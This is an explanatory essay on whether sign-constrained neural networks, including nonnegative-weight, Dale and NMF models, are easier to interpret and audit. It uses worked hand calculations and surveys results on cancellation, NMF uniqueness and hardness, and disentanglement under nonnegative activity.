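# Would sign-constrained neural networks be easier to interpret and oversee?

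## What is a sign constraint, and what counts as easier to interpret?

A sign-constrained neural network is one in which a rule fixes whether some of its internal numbers may be positive or negative. In an ordinary network, training adjusts the numbers freely and produces a mix of positive and negative values. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so anyone who wants to know why it behaves as it does has to work backwards from the numbers. That work is called interpretability, and sign constraints are one proposal for making it easier. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (2018) suggests that people analyse complicated things by breaking them into separate, understandable pieces, and that a network whose connections can only add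 may learn such pieces. The idea comes partly from nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), a method that approximates a table of nonnegative numbers by a product of two smaller nonnegative tables.

Several quite different rules go by the name of sign constraint, and a small example helps to keep them apart.

### A network to compute by hand

A network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit outputs a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight that multiplies the activation passing along it. A unit sums the weighted activations that reach it, usually adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. One common function is ReLU, max(x, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

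Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y, with all biases at zero:

h₁ = max(2x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(5x₁ − 2x₂, 0)

y = 5h₁ − 7h₂

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, h₁ is 10, h₂ is 15 − 8 = 7, and y is 50 − 49 = 1. If x₁ drops to 1, h₁ falls to 6, the sum at h₂ becomes 5 − 8 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0, and y rises to 30. Lowering x₁ raises the output even though both weights leaving x₁ are positive. To see why, one has to follow x₁ through h₂ to the weight of −7 between h₂ and y.

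### Activations, weights and whole units

The mildest constraint is on activations, and requires that no unit output a negative number. The hidden units above satisfy it, as do those of any ReLU network, whatever the signs of the weights. Some modern networks do not, such as the language model Llama 3, whose activation function, SwiGLU, can output negative numbers.

*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) defines a nonnegative-weight network as one in which every weight is zero or positive, the biases can have any sign, and the activation function never decreases. The example breaks this rule with two weights, −2 and −7. If both became positive, the network would be monotone, meaning that y could never fall when an input rose. Free biases matter because a negative bias can keep a unit at zero even when its weights are positive. For example, a unit computing max(x₁ −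 2, 0) has a positive weight, but its bias of −2 keeps it at zero until x₁ passes 2. Some researchers constrain the biases too, and *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks* (2021) treats the two cases separately.

The remaining constraint applies to whole units. In a Dale network, all the weights leaving a unit share one sign, so each unit is either excitatory (positive) or inhibitory (negative). The neurophysiologist John Eccles and his colleagues coined the phrase "Dale's principle" for the idea that a neuron releases the same chemical transmitter at all its terminals. Henry Dale never stated this idea himself, according to *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* (Svensson, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues, 2019). Some biological neurons are both excitatory and inhibitory. *Distinct release properties of glutamate/GABA co-transmission serve as a frequency-dependent filtering*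 (Hirai, Konno and colleagues, 2024) examines mouse neurons that release both excitatory glutamate and inhibitory GABA from the same terminals.

A nonnegative-weight network is a Dale network without inhibitory units. Adding inhibitory units makes subtraction possible again. In the example, h₁ and h₂ obey Dale's principle because each has only one outgoing connection. The input x₂ violates it by sending +1 to h₁ and −2 to h₂. We can fix this by adding an inhibitory unit between x₂ and h₂. The input x₂ excites the new unit with weight 1, and the new unit inhibits h₂ with weight −2. As long as x₂ is not negative, y does not change.

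In *Learning better with Dale's Law*, Li, Cornford and colleagues use networks in which every layer has this form. The layer's weight matrix is W = W_EE − W_EI W_IE, where W_EE holds the direct excitatory connections, W_IE the connections into the inhibitory units, and W_EI the connections out of them. These three matrices are nonnegative, but each entry of W can take either sign. A Dale constraint can therefore change how a layer is wired without restricting what it can compute.

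### Keeping the signs in place during training

Training moves each weight in small steps that reduce the network's error, and a step can carry a weight across zero. In the simplest remedy, called projection, the training program resets such a weight to 0. For example, a weight of 0.3 that receives an update of −0.5 becomes −0.2 and is then reset to 0. Li and colleagues do this to every weight that has changed sign. *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks* uses the same method in its simulations, clipping negative values after each step as small networks learn to reproduce images of handwritten digits.

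Reparameterization prevents forbidden weights from arising. The optimizer adjusts a free number v, and the network uses a nonnegative function of v as its weight, such as the absolute value |v| or the softplus log(1 + eᵛ). Under softplus, v = −2 gives a weight of about 0.13 and v = 3 gives about 3.05. *CANN-EUCLID* (2026), a paper on networks that model how materials deform, uses softplus because standard optimizers can then run without any constraint. Softplus weights are always above zero, so every connection remains, even if it is very weak. Projection produces weights of exactly zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain.

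For Dale networks, *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2016) factors the weight matrix into W = QD, where Q is a nonnegative matrix of connection strengths and D is a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s that sets their signs. Each column of W contains one unit's outgoing weights, so a −1 in D makes that whole column inhibitory. The paper's example has four excitatory units and one inhibitory unit, so D = diag(1, 1, 1, 1, −1), which matches the roughly 4-to-1 ratio in mammalian cortex. Training then changes only Q, using either of the methods above. Most Dale networks fix D from the start, but *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the signs during training. Each unit has a soft sign close to 1 or −1 while the network learns, and a sign of exactly 1 or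 −1 afterwards.

### When a sign means "for" or "against"

A positive weight can be read as evidence for an output, and a negative weight as evidence against it, only if the activations they multiply are never negative. This is because the next unit receives the weight times the activation. In the example, h₂ cannot be negative, so its weight of −7 can only lower y. If h₂ could equal −2, the same connection would add 14. Song and colleagues call connections excitatory or inhibitory in a model whose firing rates are never negative. They also note that nonnegative input weights are meaningful only if the inputs are nonnegative too, so they pass their inputs through a ReLU.

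Signed activations can still be readable, though. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models trained on Python code with most weights forced to zero. One of them has an internal channel that is positive on a double quotation mark and negative on a single one. A later part of the model copies this value forward to close the string with the matching mark. To tell what a weight leaving that channel supports or opposes, one has to know what both positive and negative values mean, and here both meanings are clear.

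Any signed number can be turned into two nonnegative ones:

t = max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0)

The two terms form an on/off pair. A value of 0.8 becomes (0.8, 0), and −0.8 becomes (0, 0.8), so the quotation channel would split into a double-quote unit and a single-quote unit. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) builds whole networks this way, inspired by the retina, where separate ON and OFF pathways respond to increases and decreases in light. Each pair of channels carries max(d − θ, 0) and max(−d − θ, 0), where θ is a threshold that keeps small differences d from activating either channel. A layer of n signed units needs 2n nonnegative channels.

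### Cancellation

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the hidden units of the example contribute 50 and −49 to an output of 1. An attribution, a score for how much each unit contributed, would give two large numbers, neither close to the output. Deleting h₁ changes the output to −49, and deleting h₂ changes it to 50. Raising h₁ by just a tenth, from 10 to 11, moves the output from 1 to 6. The output makes sense only when both units are considered together, and in a real layer with thousands of units, the group that must be considered together may be most of the layer.

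Attribution methods can reduce the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) proposes a rule that estimates the effect of the positive terms with the negative ones absent, and vice versa. On a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, the other rules the paper compares give all the credit to one input, while this rule splits it equally between them. But the rule changes how inputs are scored without changing the network itself.

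If weights and activations are both nonnegative, contributions cannot cancel, except against a negative bias. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, give this as a reason to prefer such networks, but add that the constraint reduces expressive power. They rewrite the function of an existing network as g − h, where g and h are both networks with nonnegative weights. In the example, their method keeps the 15 and the 8 that reach h₂ separate instead of subtracting them, so g = 5 × 10 + 7 × 8 = 106 and h = 7 × 15 = 105. The answer is still 1, but the cancellation now happens in the last step and between larger numbers. For this reason, the activations of the two halves tend to explode in deep networks, and Zimmermann and Loho have to keep re-centring them. An on/off pair avoids this problem for the one number it represents because at most one of its channels is active, so it would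 store the result as 1 − 0 instead of 106 − 105.

Positive and negative contributions still cancel in Dale networks, which may even depend on this cancellation. Li and colleagues choose the starting weights so that excitation and inhibition balance on average, and Wang and colleagues find that their trained Dale networks have a tighter balance than unconstrained ones. The constraint labels each unit as excitatory or inhibitory, but it doesn't make the sum of those contributions easier to explain from any one of them.

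### What would count as success

One test of interpretability is whether each unit has a single meaning. A polysemantic unit responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts, and Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activation affect behaviour tied to each of them. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A sign constraint that made units less polysemantic would help with the other tests too, because descriptions of a network usually start from its parts.

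Another test concerns circuits, which are small sets of units and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. A circuit is faithful if it is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, meaning that performance collapses when researchers remove the circuit and survives when they replace everything outside it with neutral values, such as averages. The string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues extracted has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across their tasks, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. Cancellation complicates these measurements. In the worked example, setting h₂ to zero leaves h₁ to produce 50 times the original output, which can't sensibly be read as a degree of sufficiency.

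An explanation should also help a person predict what a model will do. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it. For example, Gao and colleagues' model decides how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

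Oversight requires more than understanding. An auditor, someone who checks a network without having built it, may want proof that a property holds for every possible input. The auditor may also need to find a flaw that no test has revealed. Barez and colleagues suggest showing people faulty outputs, with and without an explanation, and asking them for the cause. That is easier than the auditor's task, which begins with no faulty output.

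A network can pass some of these tests and fail others. Any circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, but not a useful one, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes. Units in a small circuit can still have more than one meaning. Gao and colleagues, who call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", found that some of their nodes had other meanings on the wider training data. Knowing a weight's sign is also not enough to know its role. In ordinary networks a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, which is the problem that motivates *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). And a proof that a nonnegative-weight network is monotone holds even if every unit in it is polysemantic.

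*DUNE* (2026) measures one such trade-off in a layer of Google's small language model Gemma 3 270M. It compares the layer's own neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the layer's activity using a few features at a time. On an automated score for having one meaning, the features reach 80.2 and the neurons 63.4. But the features reproduce only 80.6% of the variance in the layer's activity, so an auditor who relies on them would miss about a fifth of it. Another version of the autoencoder reproduces 85.2% of the variance but scores 76.3.

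## When does nonnegative matrix factorization find real parts?

NMF is about as simple as a sign-constrained network can be. It has one layer of hidden units, no biases and no ReLU, and both its activations and its weights are nonnegative. This simplicity has let mathematicians work out when it recovers the parts that make up the data and when it returns something else.

### Factorizing a table of images

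Suppose V is a table of nonnegative numbers in which each column is an image and each row is a pixel. The task is to find two smaller nonnegative tables, W and H, such that

V ≈ WH

If V has n rows and m columns, then W is n by r and H is r by m, where the user picks r. Each column of W is an image of a candidate part. Each column of H lists how much of each part to add when rebuilding one of the original images. In network terms, H holds the activations of r hidden units, and W holds the weights from those units to the pixels.

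Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000), measure the error by the sum of squared differences between V and WH, and reduce it by alternating two updates:

H ← H × (WᵀV) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (VHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and the multiplication by the fraction and the division inside it are done entry by entry. Everything in the fractions is a sum of products of nonnegative numbers, so an update can shrink an entry but never make it negative. For example, suppose a single pixel has value 6, and the only part has weight 2 and coefficient 1. The reconstruction is 2 × 1 = 2. The fraction is (2 × 6)/(2 × 2 × 1) = 3, so the coefficient becomes 3 and the reconstruction becomes 6.

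The updates are gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry of H. Ordinary gradient descent would add η(WᵀV − WᵀWH) to H for some step size η, which could make an entry negative. Lee and Seung instead set η = H/(WᵀWH) for each entry, so the subtracted term cancels the old value of H and leaves only a multiplication. These steps are not small, so it isn't obvious that they reduce the error. Lee and Seung prove that the error never rises by constructing a simpler function that is at least as large as the error everywhere and equals it at the current H. The update moves to the minimum of that function, where the error can be no higher than before.

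The error may still stop falling too early. Finding the best H with W fixed is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, and the same holds for finding W with H fixed. Optimizing both together is not convex, so the updates can settle on a factorization that is better only than its neighbours. Lin points out in *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that even convergence to a local minimum had not been proved. Every local minimum is a stationary point, and nobody had shown that the updates converge to one. One difficulty is that an entry that reaches exactly zero stays there, even if raising it would reduce the error.

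### Faces with parts and faces without

Lee and Seung showed in 1999 that NMF could learn parts. They used 2,429 hand-aligned photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, and compared three ways of building a face from 49 basis images. Vector quantization represents each face by a single basis image, so its basis images were whole prototype faces. Principal component analysis (PCA) adds and subtracts basis images, many of which looked like distorted faces with no obvious meaning. The NMF basis images were small patches, with several versions of mouths, noses and other features. On word counts from 30,991 encyclopedia articles, NMF grouped related words into topics. It put "lead" in one topic with "metal" and "copper" and in another with "person" and "rules".

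They argued that parts emerge because nothing can be subtracted. In PCA, one basis image can add a moustache and another can remove it. In NMF, whatever a basis image adds stays in the picture, so a basis image of a whole face would bring unwanted features into most of the faces that used it. This is the earlier argument about cancellation, applied to what a network learns. *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (Türkmen, 2015) states as a general fact that NMF "inherently leads to a parts-based representation". The original claim was more careful and came with a warning that the method might fail on objects seen from very different viewpoints.

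NMF can fail to find parts even in faces. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), Hoyer repeated the experiment on the 1999 photographs and got parts, but when he ran NMF on another collection, the ORL database, he got basis images that covered the whole face. Other researchers had seen the same result and attributed it mainly to the ORL faces being less well aligned. If noses fall on different pixels in different photographs, no small patch of pixels corresponds to "nose". NMF also represented small patches of natural scenes poorly. Hoyer had split these patches into on/off pairs, and NMF described them with round blobs instead of the oriented edges that image processing and the visual system use.

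Hoyer's remedy was to demand sparseness, meaning that most entries of a vector are at or near zero. For a vector x with n entries, the measure is

sparseness(x) = (√n − L₁/L₂) / (√n − 1)

where L₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores about 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1. After each gradient step, Hoyer's algorithm replaces every constrained column of W or row of H with the closest nonnegative vector that has the required sparseness. As Hoyer raised the sparseness of the ORL basis images from 0.5 to 0.75, whole faces gave way to parts. For the natural scenes, a sparseness of 0.85 on the coefficients turned the blobs into oriented edges.

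On the original 1999 photographs, Hoyer got parts when he set the sparseness of the basis images to 0.8, much as in ordinary NMF, but not when he set it to 0.2. When he left the basis images free and made the coefficients sparse instead, the basis images were whole faces, like those of vector quantization. All of these runs banned subtraction, so the ban alone can't explain why parts appear.

Hoyer also lets the user choose what to make sparse. A doctor looking for diseases in a table of symptoms might expect each disease to be rare but to cause many symptoms, and would therefore make the coefficients sparse but not the "parts". This is sensible, but it means some of the structure in the result comes from the user.

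### Two matrices to factorize by hand

If two factorizations fit the data equally well, it is hard to claim that either shows the real parts. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, makes uniqueness a requirement for interpretability for this reason, and criticises PCA because its solutions can be rotated into others that are equally valid. Without sign constraints the freedom is enormous. For any invertible matrix B,

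WH = (WB)(B⁻¹H)

so every choice of B gives new parts and new coefficients with the same product. Nonnegativity rules out any B that puts a negative number in WB or B⁻¹H. How many choices survive depends on the data.

Two images of two pixels each can form the identity matrix V, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If WH = V and r = 2, then H is the inverse of W. For W with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the inverse has rows (d, −b) and (−c, a), all divided by ad − bc. If ad − bc is positive, −b and −c can't be negative, and since b and c can't be negative either, both are zero. If ad − bc is negative, the same reasoning makes a and d zero. Either way, each part is a single pixel, and the parts can only be reordered or rescaled. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) uses the general form of this fact, that a nonnegative matrix has a nonnegative inverse only if it is a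 reordered and rescaled identity. The paper calls a factorization unique when reordering and rescaling are the only changes possible.

Now let V have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). For any t between 0 and 1/2, the following is an exact nonnegative factorization:

W has rows (1, t) and (t, 1)

H has rows (2 − t, 1 − 2t) and (1 − 2t, 2 − t), all divided by 1 − t²

| t | Parts (columns of W) | Coefficients for the first image | What a part is |
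|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | a single pixel |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) | 1.875 and 0.625 | mostly one pixel |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | 2 and 0 | a whole image at half brightness |

At t = 0 the method finds parts in the sense of the 1999 experiment, while at t = 0.5 it finds prototypes, as vector quantization would. The error is zero throughout, so the answer an algorithm gives may depend on its starting values.

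The two matrices give different results because only the identity matrix contains zeros. Each of its images has a dark pixel, and a part that lights this pixel can't contribute to the image because no other part can darken the pixel again. In the second matrix, every pixel is lit in every image, so the brightness can be divided among the parts in many ways. When there are as many parts as pixels, as here, nonnegativity can determine the parts uniquely only if the data contain some zeros.

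Zeros are not always enough, though. The three-pixel images (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) can be built from the three single pixels or from the images themselves. Laurberg and colleagues give this example and show that adding a fourth image, (3, 1, 1), makes the factorization unique. Building it from the other three would take −1/2 of the first and 3/2 of each of the others, but NMF does not allow negative weights, so the parts must be the single pixels.

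### Conditions for a correct answer

In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden described such examples geometrically. Each image is an arrow from the origin, with one coordinate per pixel and no negative coordinates. With two pixels, the region of possible arrows is a quarter of the plane. The parts are also arrows in this region, and they must spread widely enough for every image to lie in the cone between them. If the images run along the edges of the region, only one such cone exists. If every pixel of every image is above some positive value, more than one cone contains them all. For example, a set of parts that each light one pixel works, and so does the same set with a faint glow added to every pixel.

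That last argument uses as many parts as pixels. With fewer parts, the data does not always need zeros. Laurberg and colleagues construct a 6×6 matrix with no zeros that has a unique factorization into three parts. Every unique factorization does need zeros in W and H. For any two parts, each must include a pixel that the other leaves dark, and each must appear in some image without the other. These conditions are necessary but do not guarantee uniqueness. In their example, the factors contain the numbers 1, 0 and α, and the factorization is unique when α is 0.3 but not when it is 0.5, although the zeros are in the same places.

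Donoho and Stodden also give conditions under which NMF must recover the true parts. They consider images of an object with several movable parts, each of which can take several positions, and require three things:

- Every image is a nonnegative sum of parts in particular positions.
- Each part has, for each position, a pixel that lights up only when the part is in that position.
- The data contain every combination of positions.

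They tested this on Swimmer, a set of 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs. Each limb has four positions, and the drawings cover all 4⁴ = 256 combinations. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions but not the torso, which is the same in every drawing, and traces of the torso appeared in several of the limbs. The geometry predicts this result because the torso is never absent, so there are no zeros to identify it as a separate part. Every drawing shows the left arm in exactly one of its positions, so adding the torso to all four versions of the left arm rebuilds every drawing perfectly.

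Even when NMF succeeds on Swimmer, it returns 16 separate pieces and doesn't indicate that four of them are the same arm. The theorem also doesn't cover the 1999 faces, since no collection of photographs combines every mouth with every pair of eyes. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so NMF may still have found real parts in those faces.

### Weaker conditions, and noise

Later work asks for less. Suppose that the coefficients of each image sum to 1, so that an image is a mixture of parts in certain proportions. With three parts, every image is a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure parts. The most convenient case is separability, in which every corner has a data point on it. In a collection of documents, this would mean that each topic has at least one document about nothing else. (Donoho and Stodden's separability is the mirror image of this, with a pixel for each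 part instead of an image.)

The sufficiently scattered condition is a weaker requirement. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) explain in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* that the region spanned by the data must contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. The data need not include pure examples, but they must include points on every side of the triangle, where one part is absent. With r parts, each part must be missing from at least r − 1 images. For the 49 parts in the face experiment, that means at least 48 photographs without each part.

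Scattered data determine a unique answer only if we also choose the smallest triangle that contains the data, which is called minimum-volume NMF. For the images (2, 1) and (1, 2), this rule gives the images themselves as the parts. That is correct if the data include pure examples and wrong if the true parts are single pixels, so the rule removes the ambiguity by adding an assumption. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves uniqueness under the same condition for a variant that spreads out the coefficients instead of pulling the parts together.

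These theorems assume that the data fit the model exactly. For minimum-volume NMF, the sufficiently scattered condition is not enough when there is noise. However small the noise, some data sets satisfy the condition and still have a best solution far from the true parts. Barbarino and colleagues fix this by requiring the data to contain more of the triangle than the inner circle does. The recovered parts are then approximately right, with an error bound that grows with the square root of the noise. If the data nearly reach the corners, the bound's noise term grows only in proportion to the noise. As the data shrink towards the circle, the amount of noise that the theorem tolerates falls to zero.

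Some errors in the data do more harm than random noise. Laurberg and colleagues made images by adding together pictures of a man, a dog and the sun, and NMF recovered the three pictures. Where the man and the dog overlapped, their brightnesses added up, whereas in a photograph one would hide the other. When the researchers dimmed the overlapping pixels far enough, the parts changed abruptly to the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself. These new parts rebuild the images well, and someone who didn't know how the images were made might well accept them. Random noise of the same overall size only blurred the original three pictures.

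### Finding the best factorization

Even when a unique answer exists, an algorithm has to find it. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that exact NMF is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Vavasis studies matrices whose rank, the number of parts they would need if signs were unrestricted, equals the number of parts allowed. The proof first restates the problem geometrically, asking whether a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can fit inside one shape while covering a given set of points.

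It then encodes logic puzzles in the points. The basic device is a square with four points, two at the midpoints of the left and right sides and two inside, above and below the centre. Exactly two triangles fit inside the square and contain all four points. One has the whole left side as an edge, and the other has the whole right side. The choice between them stands for "true" or "false". In NMF terms, the device is a small data set with exactly two factorizations, both perfect, and neither can be gradually changed into the other.

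Vavasis left open whether a proposed factorization is always easy to check, so this result does not prove NP-completeness, although researchers have often cited it as if it did. According to *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016), the set of factorizations of a matrix can be arbitrarily complicated, and in the worst case NMF is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

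Exact factorization takes polynomial time if the number of parts is small and fixed, and a matrix of rank 2 always has an exact factorization into two parts. But measured data rarely factorize exactly. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that finding the best approximation is NP-hard with just two parts, even when the matrix entries are whole numbers of modest size. Colbrook posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness for the same problem in September 2026, while Vandaele's work was under way. The problem is easy with one part, or with any number of parts if the sign constraint is removed.

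NMF is hard in the worst case, but there are fast algorithms for separable data, even when the number of parts is large. In general, though, someone who runs NMF can't be sure it has found the best factorization. Laurberg and colleagues ran the updates from 100 starting points and kept the best result, which helps but doesn't guarantee that no better factorization exists. The same uncertainty applies when someone factorizes a trained network's activations to look for its concepts.

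### More layers, and weights of either sign

A neural network has several layers, and stacking nonnegative layers brings back some of the ambiguity. *Supervised Deep Multimodal Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Brain Network Analysis* (2026) builds its table of parts as a product of several nonnegative matrices. If the product is separable, the data determine it up to reordering and rescaling, but they do not determine the individual layers. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) equals itself times the identity and also the identity times itself, so either of two layers could be that matrix while the other is the identity. Someone who studied only one layer would see something different in each case, even though the product is the same.

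Barbarino and colleagues' result on minimum-volume NMF requires only H to be nonnegative and lets W have entries of either sign. In network terms, it needs nonnegative activations but not nonnegative weights.

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) study a network of this kind. It has to reproduce its inputs, which are mixtures of several sources, through a hidden layer whose activations can't be negative, while keeping the squares of its activations and weights small. The weights and biases can have any sign. They prove that in the best such network each hidden unit follows at most one source, and every source has a unit, if and only if the sources are scattered widely enough. For two sources, this means that the region spanned by the pairs of values that occur together has to contain a certain ellipse. It tends to do so when it is close to a rectangle, with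 both high and low values of one source occurring alongside both high and low values of the other.

Earlier conditions of this type were either sufficient or necessary, but not both, so data that failed a sufficient condition might still have given the right answer. This condition is both, so if the region does not contain the ellipse, the best network does not separate the sources. The shape of the ellipse also depends on how the inputs mix the sources. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' simulations, the network separates two sources when they reach the inputs in unrelated directions and blends them when the directions partly oppose each other. In another, overlapping directions lead the network to separate sources that it would otherwise have blended. Applying the test requires knowing both the sources and the mixing, and an auditor trying to find out what a network's units mean does not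 have this information.

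## Why might nonnegative activity give each neuron one meaning?

A unit whose activations can't be negative can still respond to two things at once, because adding a large enough constant makes any mixture of signals nonnegative. However, if training also penalises large activations, adding the constant increases the penalty. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, under certain conditions, nonnegative activations incur the smallest penalty when each unit responds to at most one of the factors that vary in the data. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. Both constraints imitate biology, since a neuron can't fire at a negative rate and uses energy when it fires.

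### The price of mixing

Suppose two factors, e₁ and e₂, vary independently, like the position and the brightness of an object. Each has mean zero and variance σ², and ranges from −a to a. A linear unit that follows both outputs

z = m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + b

The unit's energy is the average of z². The factors average zero, so the average of z is b, and

energy = variance of z + b²

To keep z from going negative, b must offset the lowest value that the rest of the sum can reach. Because the factors are independent, they sometimes take their worst values together, and the sum falls to −a(|m₁| + |m₂|). The smallest allowed bias is therefore a(|m₁| + |m₂|), and its square is

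b² = a²(m₁² + m₂²) + 2a²|m₁||m₂|

The variance of z is σ²(m₁² + m₂²), so the first term of b² is just a²/σ² times the variance. This gives

energy = (1 + a²/σ²) × variance + 2a²|m₁||m₂|

For a given variance, only the last term depends on how the unit's weights are distributed between the factors. That term is zero when one of the weights is zero and positive otherwise.

If the factors are uniform on [−1, 1], then a = 1 and σ² = 1/3. A unit with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has a variance of 1/3 and needs a bias of 1.4, so its energy is 1/3 + 1.96, or about 2.29. A unit with weights 1 and 0 has the same variance but needs a bias of only 1, so its energy is about 1.33. If negative activations were allowed, neither unit would need a bias and both would have an energy of 1/3, so the pure unit's lower energy comes entirely from its smaller bias.

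Whittington and colleagues' first theorem sums this calculation over all units. It holds the total variance fixed, since otherwise the network could reduce its energy by setting all activity to zero. In every minimum-energy representation, each unit then encodes at most one factor. But the theorem doesn't require the network to represent every factor, so a single unit that varies with e₁ but not e₂ also reaches the minimum.

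Their second theorem replaces the fixed variance with a task. The network receives mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct them exactly from its units. The squares of its read-out weights must add up to a fixed total, because otherwise it could keep halving its activations and doubling its weights. The theorem assumes that the factors enter the data in perpendicular directions and with equal strength, which is roughly true when a few factors are spread at random over many inputs. In the solution with the least activity, each factor has at least one unit and no unit represents more than one factor.

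### Taking the constraints away

To test the theory, Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with 188 hidden units on scrambled versions of six independent factors. With nonnegative activations and penalties on both activity and weights, the networks formed a separate sub-network for each factor. When the researchers removed any one of these three conditions, the units mixed factors. They found the same with linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs into a few hidden units and reconstruct the inputs from those units, and with deep autoencoders trained on nonlinear mixtures.

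They also trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers to report linear combinations of the factors' values. When the inputs were linear mixtures, all five layers disentangled the factors. When the researchers cubed every input, only the later layers did. The early layers had to undo the cubing, so their activity could not be the linear function of the factors that the theory assumes. Someone examining such a network from the input side would see the mixed units first, even though the data had only six factors and the training was designed to separate them.

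A harder test used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images that vary in six factors, such as the shape and colour of an object. The networks were variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few noisy numbers. They were scored on how much more information the most informative unit carried about each factor than the second most informative unit. Stronger weight penalties raised this score, generally above that of β-VAE, a standard method for getting separate units to represent separate factors. Adding a ReLU to β-VAE also raised its score.

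Sparsity does not seem to be the cause, although ReLU also makes many activations exactly zero. Whittington and colleagues replaced their constraints with a penalty on the absolute values of the activations, which encourages sparsity, and the units stayed mixed at every strength they tried. This penalty favours mixing because mixed units can have smaller absolute values on average. For two independent factors e₁ and e₂, each uniform on [−1, 1], the absolute values of units that output e₁ and e₂ add up to 1 on average, compared with 0.94 for units that output (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2.

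That result depends on the factors being active nearly all the time. If e₁ is 1 and e₂ is 0, the pure units total 1 and the mixed units total 1.41, so the penalty favours the pure units. Whittington and colleagues also found that the sparsity penalty separated six categories when only one was present at a time. Most of the features a language model might track are absent from any given sentence, so the penalty's failure on factors that are nearly always active may not carry over to language.

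### An error in the second theorem

The second theorem, as first published, was false. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found a mistake in the proof, and Whittington and colleagues issued a correction with a counterexample. The proof ignored changes in activity that have no effect on the output, which are possible when a network has more units than factors. For example, if the read-out subtracts unit 3 from unit 1, raising both by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Such changes can keep activity nonnegative without the penalty for a constant bias.

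The counterexample has two factors, again uniform on [−1, 1], and four units. It first mixes the factors:

u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2

v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2

The four units are max(u, 0), max(−u, 0), max(v, 0) and max(−v, 0), the on/off pairs for u and v, and each unit responds to both factors. Subtracting within each pair recovers u and v, which in turn give back the factors. For instance, if e₁ = 0.6 and e₂ = 0.2, the units output about 0.57, 0, 0.28 and 0, and e₁ is recovered as (0.57 + 0.28)/√2, or about 0.6.

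Only one unit in each pair is active at a time, so the squares of the activations add up to u² + v², which equals e₁² + e₂² and averages 2/3. The best linear solution with read-out weights of the same total size has pure units and averages 4/3, twice as much. Whittington and colleagues also show that no nonnegative representation with such a read-out can average less than 2/3, so a fully entangled network can reach the minimum.

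Pure units, the on/off pairs of e₁ and e₂, also have an energy penalty of 2/3, because mixing the factors in this way leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. So with on/off pairs, the energy penalty favors neither mixed nor pure units. In the first theorem, mixing increased the penalty because of the bias, which on/off pairs don't have.

The corrected theorem assumes that each unit's activity is a linear function of the factors. A ReLU unit that switches off for some inputs breaks this assumption, and ReLU is the usual way to make activations nonnegative. So for most networks of interest, the support for the claim is experimental. The deep networks in the experiments separated their factors, but the networks were small, and the researchers had chosen the factors to be independent.

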